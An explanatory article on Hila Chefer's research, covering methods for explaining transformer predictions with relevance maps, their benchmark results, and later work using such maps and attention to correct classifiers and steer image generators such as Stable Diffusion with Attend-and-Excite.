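# Hila Chefer's research on explaining and steering transformer models

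## Hila Chefer and the problem of explaining transformers in 2020

Hila Chefer is a computer vision researcher who works on explaining and controlling transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image classifiers and generators. Her best-known work includes two methods, both published at conferences in 2021, that show which parts of an input led a transformer to its prediction. It also includes Attend-and-Excite (2023), which adjusts an image generator while it runs so that the picture matches the text prompt more closely. She did her PhD at Tel Aviv University with Lior Wolf and lists internships at Meta AI, Google Research and Google DeepMind during those years. At Google she worked on the video generator Lumiere, and at Meta on VideoJAM, a training method for more believable motion in generated video.

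The first of the two explanation methods came out of Chefer's master's thesis. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) describes her contribution as master's research, though lecture biographies, such as the one in ELLIS Unit Jena's *Toward Generative Models that Understand the Visual World*, tend to count it as part of her doctorate. By 2026 she was a research scientist at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators. There Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026) presented a way to train image, video and audio generators without using features from a separate pretrained encoder, in *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*. In May 2025 she announced an assistant professorship at Tel Aviv University, starting in October 2026. The Weizmann Institute of Science's notice for a seminar on 14 May 2026, *Self-Flow*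 (2026), still listed the post as upcoming.

### How a transformer classifies an image

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. The vision transformer, or ViT, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020, cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 tokens. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. The model adds an extra token at the front, called [CLS], which corresponds to no part of the image. This token gathers information from the others layer by layer, and the classifier uses only its final vector to make a prediction.

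The gathering happens through attention. From every token's vector a layer computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how well the two fit. A function called softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ as the length of a query vector, the computation is

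$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = A V .$$

Row $i$ of the attention map $A$ holds the weights token $i$ places on every token, including itself. The output $O$ gives each token an average of the value vectors, weighted by its row of $A$. If the [CLS] token has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, its output is 0.7 times the first token's value vector, plus 0.2 times the second's, plus 0.1 times the third's.

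A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values. The base-size ViT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single image produces 144 attention maps, each a table of 197 by 197 weights. A skip connection then adds the layer's input to the output of the attention step, so each token keeps what it already held and attention adds to it. Next, a small conventional network with its own skip connection processes each token separately, and the next layer begins.

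### What a relevance map can tell

A relevance map scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to a given prediction. For a ViT, the map has 196 scores, which software can arrange in a 14-by-14 grid, enlarge to the size of the photograph and display as a heatmap. Chefer and colleagues intended the maps for practical uses such as debugging a model and checking that its decisions are fair and unbiased.

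The map shows which inputs mattered, but not what the network computed from them. If the heatmap for "dog" lights up over the animal's head, the classifier may have used the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the collar just below. Two classifiers that work quite differently could produce the same heatmap.

It is unclear whether a good map for a picture of a dog should cover the whole dog or only the few scattered spots that determined the model's decision. Covering the whole dog pleases human viewers and helps with later tasks such as cutting the object out of the image. Chefer and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no uniform definition of relevance, and they chose not to settle on one. They said their aim was to do better on the benchmarks that the field already accepted. This is a reasonable way to make progress, but it means that the case for their maps depends on how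 good those benchmarks are.

It is also important for an explanation method to be class-specific, which many methods in 2020 were not. A class-specific method returns a different map for each class. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, for example, it returns one map for "dog" and another for "cat", because the evidence for each is in a different place.

### The tools available in 2020

The most common way to explain a transformer's prediction was to take the last layer's attention map, average it over the heads, and read off the row of the [CLS] token. This needed almost no extra computation, since the model had already computed the weights. But attention weights depend only on queries and keys, so the method ignores the values. A token with a large weight and a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing, yet it appears important on the map. The method also ignores the earlier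 layers, which is arguably worse. By the last layer, the token that started as patch 50 has absorbed content from all over the image, so a high weight on it can no longer be read as a high weight on patch 50.

Averaging over the heads adds another distortion. Elena Voita and colleagues found in 2019 that heads differ widely in importance, and Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) cite this finding in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* as the reason a plain average misleads.

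Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to bring the other layers back in. For each layer $b$ it averages the attention maps over the heads (written $\mathbb{E}_h$), adds the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the skip connection, and multiplies the results together:

$$\hat{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h A^{(b)}, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(1)} \hat{A}^{(2)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(B)},$$

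where layer 1 is the one nearest the output and layer $B$ the one nearest the input. The product adds up influence along every path through the network. If the [CLS] token draws on token 7 with weight 0.5 in the last layer, and token 7 drew on token 3 with weight 0.4 in the layer before, that path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the influence of token 3.

Rollout treats the network as if attention combined linearly from layer to layer, which it does not. The formula also does not depend on the class, so it produces the same map for "dog" as for "cat". Because softmax weights are never negative, rollout cannot represent evidence against a class. A patch that raised the "dog" score and a patch that lowered it by the same amount appear the same in the map if the [CLS] token drew on them equally. Chefer and colleagues observed that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens, but it was still used, including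 in the paper that introduced ViT.

Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published Grad-CAM in 2017 for convolutional networks, the older standard design for image models. Its maps depend on the class being explained because it uses the gradients of that class's score. The gradient of the "dog" score with respect to some internal number measures how much the score would change if that number changed slightly. Grad-CAM takes the features from the network's last convolutional layer, weights them by their gradients for the chosen class and sums them into a map.

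To adapt this method to a ViT, Chefer and colleagues applied it to the last attention layer, using the [CLS] token's row of attention weights in place of convolutional features. Applying it to the transformer's final output would produce an empty map, because the classifier reads only the [CLS] token there and the gradient is zero at every image patch. The map from the last attention layer is class-specific, but like raw attention, it depends on one layer near the end and ignores the layers before it.

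### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, short for layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the other direction. Sebastian Bach and colleagues published it in 2015. It places a relevance of 1 on the class in question and hands that amount backward through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. At each step, every output passes its relevance to the inputs that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

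$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j^{+} w_{ji}^{+}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'}^{+} w_{j'i}^{+}} \, R_i .$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of input $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight that connects it to output $i$, and $R_i$ is the relevance already assigned to output $i$. The small plus sign means that negative numbers count as zero. Conservation requires that the total relevance stay the same from each layer to the next, so that $\sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i$.

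For example, an output with relevance 1 might have two inputs. The first input is 2 with weight 3, so it contributes 6. The second is 1 with weight 2, so it contributes 2. The first input receives 6/8 = 0.75 of the relevance and the second receives 2/8 = 0.25, so the total is still 1.

If the second input is instead −1 and its weight is −2, their product is still 2, so the input raises the output as much as before. But the plus signs set both negative factors to zero, so the rule assigns all the relevance to the first input. This cannot happen in the networks LRP was designed for, because they use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero before passing it on. Transformers typically use other functions, such as GELU, which lets some negative values through.

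Dropping the plus signs and dividing the true contributions by their true sum does not help much. Contributions of 100 and −99 add up to 1, so if the output has relevance 1, one input gets a relevance of 100 and the other −99. These scores still sum to 1, as conservation requires, but they are useless. Chefer and colleagues showed that skip connections are prone to this kind of blow-up because they add two streams of numbers that can have opposite signs.

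Attention causes a different failure. In an ordinary layer, the weights are fixed after training and receive no relevance, but in the product $AV$ both factors depend on the input, so both receive it. The general form of the rule calculates each factor's share by multiplying the factor by its gradient and dividing by the output. For a single product $a \cdot v$, that share is 1 for both factors, so each receives the full relevance and the total doubles.

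Voita and colleagues had already applied LRP to a transformer in 2019, but only to rank attention heads and prune the less relevant ones. They did not carry the relevance back to the input, so they produced no relevance map.

### Two tests for a relevance map

Nobody has an answer key for what a network relied on, so researchers test relevance maps indirectly. The perturbation test removes parts of the input in the order that the map dictates and watches the model's accuracy. It has two versions:

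- In the positive perturbation test the most relevant pixels go first. If the map is right, accuracy should fall steeply.
- In the negative perturbation test the least relevant pixels go first. If the map is right, the model should keep its accuracy for a long time.

Chefer and colleagues ran both tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and reported the area under the accuracy curve. A good map gives a low area in the positive test and a high area in the negative test. They built the maps once for the model's predicted class and once for the true class.

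The segmentation test compares the map with the outline that human annotators drew around the object. The test used 4,276 ImageNet images from 445 categories. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the map correctly places inside or outside the object, counting pixels above the map's mean value as inside. Mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) divides the area where the map and outline overlap by the total area they cover together. Mean average precision (mAP) scores the map without a threshold. A similar benchmark for text uses film reviews in which people marked the passages that justify a verdict.

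The perturbation test aims to measure faithfulness, meaning how well the map reflects what the model relied on. However, a half-masked photograph looks unlike anything the model saw in training, a problem that Chefer and others later took up. The segmentation test comes closer to measuring plausibility, or how convincing the map looks to people. If a classifier recognises trains by the rails, a map that correctly highlights the rails would lose points in the segmentation test.

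Chefer and colleagues tested the existing tools on ViT and obtained the following scores, in percentages. The perturbation columns use maps for the predicted class. "Partial LRP" follows Voita and colleagues and uses LRP only to weight the heads of the last attention layer.

| Method | Positive test (lower is better) | Negative test (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
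| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |

LRP's scores in the two perturbation tests differ by only about 1.5 points, and a map that ranked pixels at random would score the same in both on average. LRP's ranking therefore carried almost no information about what the model needed. It also barely responded to the class, since switching from the predicted class to the true one moved the positive score by 0.01. The people who adapted these tools to ViT were also proposing a rival method, and for Grad-CAM they report only the best adaptation they found.

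Grad-CAM was the only tool in the table whose maps visibly changed with the class, but it did worse than rollout on every measure. ImageNet photographs mostly show one main object, so a method that ignores the class probably loses little on them. Grad-CAM uses only the last attention layer, but that alone cannot explain its poor result, since partial LRP takes its map from the same layer and beat rollout on three of the five measures.

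## The two relevance methods of 2021

Chefer, Gur and Wolf published two responses to these failures in 2021, four months apart. Transformer Attribution repairs LRP so that it can run through a whole transformer, then combines the resulting relevance with gradients and multiplies the results across layers, as rollout does. Generic Attention Explainability drops LRP and adds rules for cross-attention, in which tokens of one kind, such as words, draw on tokens of another kind, such as image patches. Karim and Wildes (2023) call the first method "Total Relevance Propagation" in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*.

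### Running LRP through a transformer

Transformer Attribution begins as LRP does, with a relevance of 1 on the class in question. In layers with fixed weights, it passes relevance only along contributions that are zero or positive:

$$R_j = \sum_{i:\,(i,j)\in q} \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j':\,(i,j')\in q} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\, R_i, \qquad q = \{(i,j) : x_j w_{ji} \ge 0\}.$$

This rule checks the sign of the product of input and weight rather than the sign of each factor, so an input of −1 with a weight of −2 now receives its share of relevance. An input that lowers the output still receives none, and the terms in the denominator can no longer cancel out.

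Skip connections need a different treatment because relevance scores can blow up when the two streams being added have opposite signs. Suppose the stream that bypasses the attention step carries 1000, the attention step adds −999, and the output of 1 has a relevance of 1. The general LRP rule, from which Chefer and colleagues start, assigns a relevance of 1000 to the first stream and −999 to the second. Such scores can compound on the way back to the input through the 24 skip connections of a base-size ViT.

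The fix is a normalization. Let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the total relevance that the plain rule assigns to the two streams, and let $S$ be the total that arrived from the layer above. Each score in the first stream becomes

$$\bar{R}^{u}_j = R^{u}_j \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{S}{S_u},$$

and the second stream follows the same formula with $u$ and $v$ swapped. The first fraction sets the stream's share by the size of its total, ignoring the sign. The second rescales the scores so that they add up to that share. In the example, the streams receive 1000/1999 and 999/1999, or about 0.50 each. The second stream gets a positive share even though it pulled the output down, so this step discards the direction of its effect.

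The same formula repairs the product $AV$, where the plain rule doubles the total. After normalization each factor receives half of the relevance.

Chefer and colleagues prove that the normalization preserves the overall total and keeps each stream's total between zero and the total relevance received, but their proof does not limit individual scores. For example, if one stream carries the pair (1000, −999) and the other carries (−999, 1000), both outputs are 1. With a relevance of 1 on each output, each stream's total is also 1, so the normalization leaves the scores of 1000 and −999 unchanged.

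### Combining relevance with gradients

On its way back, LRP gives a relevance score to every attention weight in every head. These scores form a table $R$ of the same shape as the attention map $A$. The method also computes $\nabla A$, the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each weight. It combines the two in each layer $b$ and then multiplies across the layers:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}.$$

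The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and the plus sign again sets negative results to zero. The rest is the rollout formula, with a class-dependent term in place of the attention map. The dependence on class probably comes mostly from the gradients, since the results of LRP alone hardly changed with the class.

The [CLS] row of $C$ holds the explanation. Dropping the [CLS] token's own entry leaves one score per patch. These scores no longer add up to 1, because multiplying by gradients breaks the conservation that holds during the LRP stage.

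### Results on images and film reviews

The table gives the ViT results for the predicted class, along with three reduced versions of the method that Chefer and colleagues tested.

| Method | Positive test (lower is better) | Negative test (higher is better) | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
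| Without gradients (attention weights instead) | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Only the layer nearest the output | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| Only a layer near the input | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |

Transformer Attribution beat every earlier tool on all of these measures and on pixel accuracy and mAP. Its margin was large in the positive perturbation test, but in the negative test it led rollout by only about one point, though Chefer and colleagues describe both margins as large.

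Using the true class instead of the predicted one improved the positive score to 16.04 and the negative score to 55.04. This is expected of a class-specific method, because the test counts correct answers, and a map of the evidence for the correct class better shows which pixels the model needs to answer correctly. The paper also gives examples of photographs with two kinds of animal, such as a dog and a cat, where the maps for the two classes clearly differ, but it does not score them.

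Most of the improvement over raw attention comes from combining relevance and gradients in the layer nearest the output. Raw attention from that layer has an mIoU of 46.37. The combination raises it to 59.93, and multiplying across all the layers adds only two more points. The full method also beats partial LRP, which takes its map from the same layer, by four points of mIoU. About half of that gain comes from the combination and the rest from the other layers. The single-layer version does slightly worse than rollout in the negative test, so the earlier layers also carry useful information.

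For the film-review benchmark, Chefer and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether a review was positive or negative. They then compared each method's 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens with the marked passages. Transformer Attribution matched the passages best at every token count. Rollout mostly highlighted the token that separates pieces of text, while Grad-CAM often highlighted evidence for the opposite verdict.

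Chefer and colleagues noticed that this benchmark gives partial LRP an undeserved advantage. The annotators marked whole sentences, and partial LRP, being insensitive to the class, highlights both the positive and the negative words in a sentence. BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the maps showed the two pieces supporting opposite verdicts.

### Generic Attention Explainability

The second method puts the attention weights where the first had LRP relevance:

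$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\big((\nabla A \odot A)^{+}\big).$$

Multiplying a weight by its gradient roughly estimates how much the class score would fall if that weight dropped to zero. The estimate is not exact because the score in a deep network does not change linearly with the weight.

The gradient also deals with one of the main objections to raw attention maps, that they ignore the value vectors. Since $O = AV$, the gradient for the weight that token $i$ places on token $j$ is

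$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial O_i} \cdot v_j ,$$

where $y$ is the class score and $v_j$ is token $j$'s value vector. If the value vector is close to zero, the gradient is too, and the token gets almost no credit however large its attention weight.

Here is an invented example with two heads and two image patches, A and B. The [CLS] token's remaining attention goes to other tokens.

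| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean over heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to patch A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Attention to patch B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Gradient for patch A | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Gradient for patch B | −0.3 | −0.5 | |
| Product for patch A, negatives set to zero | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.185 |
| Product for patch B, negatives set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the attention alone gives both patches a score of 0.4. Weighting it by the gradients gives patch A 0.185 and patch B 0, because more attention to patch B would have lowered the class score. If the gradients had the opposite signs for another class, patch A would score 0 and patch B would score (0.03 + 0.35)/2 = 0.19, so the same attention weights would produce the opposite explanation.

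The method sets negative products to zero before it averages across heads, so a patch can score well even if its net effect is zero. For example, a patch with a product of 0.35 in one head and −0.35 in the other would score 0.175. Transformer Attribution has the same property, so both methods show which patches supported a class without subtracting the evidence against it.

To combine the layers, the method keeps a running relevance matrix $R$. This is a different quantity from the LRP relevance above. It starts as the identity matrix, because at first each token contains only itself, and each layer updates it, beginning with the one nearest the input:

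$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} \cdot R .$$

Suppose patch A had drawn on a third patch, C, with a score of 0.1 in the previous layer. When the [CLS] token draws on patch A with a score of 0.185, patch C receives 0.185 × 0.1 = 0.0185. The update multiplies $R$ by $I + \bar{A}$, so for a ViT the final result has the same form as the product in Transformer Attribution. The two methods differ only in whether $\bar{A}$ uses LRP relevance or the attention weight.

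### Models that combine images and text

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on two models that answer questions about photographs. VisualBERT puts the words and image regions into a single sequence, so the update above is enough. LXMERT processes words and regions separately and links them through cross-attention, which requires four relevance matrices. The two that track how words depend on words and how regions depend on regions start as identity matrices. The two that track how words depend on regions and how regions depend on words start at zero, because words and regions have not yet exchanged any information.

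When a word attends to an image region through cross-attention, the method credits that region and any other regions whose content that region had already taken in. If the region had also taken in information from words in the question, the method credits those words too. Later, when one word attends to another, the method adds the second word's relevance scores for the image regions to the first word's, weighted by the attention between them. LXMERT's [CLS] token is part of the text sequence, so its row in the word-to-word matrix gives the relevance of each word, and its row in the word-to-region matrix gives the relevance of each image region.

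Cross-attention also needs its own normalization. Multiplying by gradients makes the accumulated scores small, so the 1s from the identity matrix would outweigh them. The method therefore rescales each token's accumulated scores to add up to 1 before applying the cross-attention rule, so that the token's own content and what it absorbed from its neighbours count equally.

For the tests, Chefer and colleagues took 10,000 random questions from a standard visual question-answering dataset. They removed either words or image regions and left the other intact. Accuracy never reached zero, because a model can often guess the answer from the question or the picture alone.

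| Test | Generic Attention Explainability | Transformer Attribution | Best older tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, image, negative | 63.24 | 61.46 | 61.34 |
| LXMERT, image, positive | 51.10 | 52.75 | 52.82 |
| LXMERT, text, negative | 48.70 | 48.24 | 45.15 |
| LXMERT, text, positive | 21.61 | 21.68 | 24.22 |
| VisualBERT, image, negative | 68.40 | 68.19 | 67.68 |
| VisualBERT, image, positive | 49.90 | 49.39 | 50.85 |
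| VisualBERT, text, negative | 52.79 | 49.68 | 46.99 |
| VisualBERT, text, positive | 31.66 | 33.91 | 36.52 |

The new method scored best on seven of the eight tests, although several of the gaps are a fraction of a point. It led by just under two points on the LXMERT image tests, which are the ones that depend on the cross-attention rules. Transformer Attribution had no rules for cross-attention, so its LXMERT image scores come from an adaptation that uses only the last cross-attention map.

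An ablation in the appendix supports the running sum. When Chefer and colleagues kept only each layer's newest contribution, the LXMERT image scores were 60.41 in the negative test and 60.40 in the positive one. Removing the highest-ranked regions hurt the model about as much as removing the lowest-ranked ones, so the ranking had become useless. Removing the normalization made less difference. The negative image score worsened by 0.75 points, and the positive one improved by half a point.

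### Finding objects with DETR

DETR is an object detector whose encoder processes the image and whose decoder finds objects in it. The decoder uses tokens called queries, each of which can represent one object. Cross-attention passes information only from the encoded image to the queries, so the method needs one matrix fewer than for LXMERT. The row for a given query shows which parts of the image led to that query's detection.

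DETR was trained only to draw boxes around objects and name them. Chefer and colleagues turned its relevance maps into outlines and compared them with the human-drawn outlines for 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They kept detections with a probability above 50% and used a standard thresholding method to separate each object from its background. Generic Attention Explainability reached an average precision of 13.1, against 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. On large objects, it scored 24.6 against 12.4.

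These scores come from a lenient test. COCO normally requires an outline to overlap the true one by at least 0.5, measured as intersection over union. Chefer and colleagues lowered the minimum to 0.2 because relevance maps often have holes or come in separate pieces. They also gave no separate score for small objects. According to the project's instructions, reproduced on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the evaluation used thresholds from 0.2 to 0.95. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that under a stricter threshold the older methods did little better than chance, and the new one only two to three times better.

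Still, the new method's lead is much wider here than in the question-answering tests, and the ablations reduce performance more. Chefer and colleagues found that average precision fell to 11.7 without the normalization and to 11.5 when the cross-attention rule left out the context tokens had gained through self-attention. They suggest that LXMERT is less sensitive because it receives only 36 preselected image regions, and the top one is often enough to answer the question.

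### Why LRP could go

On ViT, where the two methods differ only in their use of LRP, they nearly tied. Generic Attention Explainability was slightly better than Transformer Attribution in the negative test (54.61 against 54.16, where higher is better) and slightly worse in the positive test (17.32 against 17.03, where lower is better). Maps for the true class gave the same pattern. VisualBERT has no cross-attention, so the methods again differ only in their use of LRP, and the version without it did better in three of four tests.

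Chefer and colleagues also put LRP back into the new method and repeated the LXMERT tests. The negative image score fell from 63.24 to 62.41, the positive one stayed at 51.10, and both text scores got slightly worse. They concluded that LRP was unnecessary even for models that use only self-attention, and recommended omitting it because it is complicated to implement.

The perturbation tests are good evidence for this. But the second paper reports no segmentation scores for ViT, and the DETR comparison changes the cross-attention rules at the same time as it removes LRP. LRP may therefore still help a map cover the whole object, which the perturbation tests would not necessarily reveal.

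Generic Attention Explainability takes much less programming than LRP. LRP needs a separate backward rule for every operation in the network, so a programmer has to write a custom version of every layer before explaining any predictions. Generic Attention Explainability needs only the attention maps and their gradients. Standard software already computes gradients for training, and a few hooks, short functions attached to the attention layers, can record both. The first method's project description, also on Ecosyste.ms, lists the second as faster and more general. *There is More to Attention* (2025) later compared running times on ViT and likewise found that the slowest methods tested were those that propagate relevance from the output back to the input.

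Some researchers kept working on LRP for transformers, including in *Revisiting LRP* (2025), but the simpler formula spread widely. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) lists adaptations of it for speech models that detect signs of depression and for detectors of fake audio.

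## Using explanations to correct and steer models, from 2022

Generic Attention Explainability builds its relevance maps from attention weights and gradients, so the maps are differentiable. A researcher can therefore specify what a good map should look like, measure how much the actual map differs from it, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. Chefer and her co-authors began doing this with classifiers in 2022. They later steered image and video generators in a similar way, using other internal signals instead of relevance maps.

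### Making CLIP use the right words

In *No Token Left Behind*, Paiss, Chefer and Wolf (2022) worked with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. To classify a photograph with CLIP without further training, a program inserts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}" and picks the class with the highest score. An earlier method, CoOp, replaces the template's hand-written words with learned tokens, which are vectors tuned on a few labelled images. With only one image per class, the tokens often describe accidental details of that image, so the score depends too little on the class name.

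Paiss and colleagues added a loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce. For each class, they divided the relevance of the class name by the total relevance of the other words in the template. The loss falls when this ratio is high for the correct class and low for the others.

They tested a version of CLIP that processes images with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With 16 learned tokens and one example per class, adding the loss to CoOp raised ImageNet accuracy from 54.45% to 58.13%. Hand-written templates reach 58.18% without any examples, so the loss mostly recovered accuracy that the tuning had lost. With 4 learned tokens, accuracy was 59.05% with the loss and 57.63% with CoOp alone.

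Paiss and colleagues also applied the idea to image editing. An existing editing method searched for an image with a high CLIP score for "A person with purple hair" and changed the colour of the shirt and the background. When they added a reward for relevance on the words "purple" and "hair", the edit matched the request.

### Moving a classifier away from the background

Image classifiers often rely on an object's surroundings. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) describe a vision transformer that labelled a bus a snowplow because there was snow in the picture. Another model labelled a porcupine by the ocean a sea lion. Some relevance maps covered only a few scattered spots on the object.

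Their remedy was to fine-tune the classifier, that is, to train it a little further, with three losses. Let $R$ be the relevance map, $S$ a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\bar{S}$ the reverse mask. MSE is the mean squared difference between its two arguments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bg}} = \mathrm{MSE}(R \odot \bar{S},\, 0), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fg}} = \mathrm{MSE}(R \odot S,\, 1), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = -\log p(\hat{y}).$$

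The background loss pushes relevance outside the object towards 0, and the foreground loss pushes relevance on the object towards 1. The confidence loss raises the probability $p$ of $\hat{y}$, the class the model already predicts, to keep its outputs close to those of the original model. The three losses have weights of 1.6, 0.24 and 0.2 in the total loss. Chefer and colleagues kept the foreground weight low because a classifier should still be able to focus on particular features of an object.

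The team used 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The masks came either from human annotators or from a program that finds objects without human labels, and the automatic masks worked at least as well. The team used the same loss weights for several sizes of three kinds of vision transformer.

Average accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, whose photographs vary the background, rotation and viewpoint. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell slightly. When setting the learning rate, the team had accepted a drop of up to 2 or 3% on their validation images.

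These results suggest that the maps track something the models use. If the relevance on the background had nothing to do with the predictions, removing it would probably not help on new photographs. The gains were smaller on artistic renditions (2.7 points) and sketches (0.9 points), which often have a plain background or none, as expected if the improvement came from relying less on backgrounds.

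This does not prove that the maps accurately explain the model's reasoning, however. They are made of attention weights and gradients, so training the model to change them also changes how it processes the background, even if the original maps explained its reasoning poorly. Chefer and colleagues also found that without the confidence loss, the maps came to resemble the object masks while accuracy collapsed, so a model can learn to produce a plausible map without classifying well.

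Two older methods that penalise the gradients of background pixels preserved ImageNet accuracy but gained less on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The transformer maps may be a better training signal than plain gradients, but the comparison does not isolate their effect, because the older methods also lacked the foreground and confidence losses and were hard for the team to tune.

### How Attend-and-Excite works

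In *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues moved from classifiers to Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model from 2022 that generates images. In training, software adds noise to an image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy version and a caption. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes some of it at each of 50 steps. It works on a latent, a compressed form of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

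The prompt influences the image through cross-attention, in which each image patch spreads weights adding up to 1 over the prompt's tokens. Every patch must draw on some token, but a token can be left out. For "a cat and a frog", all the patches may put their weight on "cat" and on minor words, leaving no frog in the picture. Chefer and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic neglect".

Attend-and-Excite corrects the latent during generation and leaves the model's weights alone. At each of roughly the first 25 steps, it does the following:

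1. It runs the network on the current latent $z_t$ and averages the cross-attention maps over heads and layers at a resolution of 16 by 16 patches.
2. It discards the token that marks the start of the text, which always receives a large weight, and applies softmax again to the rest.
3. It takes the map $A_t^s$ for each subject word $s$ and smooths it, so that a patch scores highly only if its neighbours do too. Without smoothing, a single patch that looks like part of an animal could satisfy the method.
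4. It computes a loss for each subject word from the highest value in its map, and keeps the largest loss.
5. It shifts the latent in the direction that reduces this loss, then runs the network again to complete the step.

In symbols, with $\alpha_t$ as the size of the shift:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = 1 - \max(A_t^s), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \max_s \mathcal{L}_s, \qquad z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t} \mathcal{L}.$$

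Suppose the smoothed maps for "a cat and a frog" peak at 0.7 for "cat" and 0.1 for "frog". The losses are 0.3 and 0.9, and only the larger one determines the update. Its gradient shows how to change the latent so that some region draws more on "frog". If later updates raise the frog's peak to 0.75, its loss falls to 0.25, below the cat's 0.3, so the next update strengthens the cat.

One update per step may not be enough, because an object that has not started to form early will not appear at all. The method therefore repeats the update at steps 0, 10 and 20 until every subject word's peak is at least 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. In the example, the frog's peak of 0.1 already passes at step 0. If the peaks were still 0.7 for the cat and 0.1 for the frog at step 10, the method would keep updating until the frog reached 0.5. At step 20, it would have to raise both to 0.8. The thresholds rise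 gradually because too many updates at once can push the latent out of distribution and make the image incoherent.

The method uses attention weights directly, without the relevance rules of 2021. Omitting them is less of a problem here than in a classifier, because the aim is to change the image, and anyone can check whether the frog appears.

When Stable Diffusion leaves out the frog, the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant regions, so Chefer and colleagues call it misleading as an explanation. After the correction, the map highlights the frog, and they say it can count as a faithful explanation. Their examples show that the map highlights the area where the object appears, which is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a perturbation test would give.

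### Results and limits of Attend-and-Excite

Each of the 276 test prompts combined two animals, an animal and a coloured object, or two coloured objects. Each method generated 64 images per prompt. An image-captioning model described every image, and CLIP measured how similar the captions were to the prompts. In a separate study, 65 people saw sets of images from four methods and chose the set that best matched the prompt.

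| Prompts | Caption similarity, Stable Diffusion | Caption similarity, Attend-and-Excite | Votes for Stable Diffusion | Votes for Attend-and-Excite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 0.767 | 0.806 | 2.32% | 90.70% |
| Animal and object | 0.793 | 0.830 | 13.92% | 77.64% |
| Two objects | 0.765 | 0.811 | 5.71% | 77.16% |

The remaining votes went to two earlier methods for the same problem, Composable Diffusion and StructureDiffusion. Captions were useful because comparing images directly with prompts can miss omitted or blended objects. A picture of a cat alone can score well against "a cat and a dog", and a car shaped like a bird can score well for both "car" and "bird". Composable Diffusion often produced such blends.

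The user study covered only 30 prompts, but the margins are too wide for that to matter much. Participants judged which images matched the prompt, not which looked best, so the study does not show whether the method reduces image quality.

The method also matched colours to objects more accurately, although the loss has no term for colour. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, the network that processes the prompt before generation begins. In "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the encoded token for "cat" already contains information from "blue", so strengthening the cat should also strengthen its colour.

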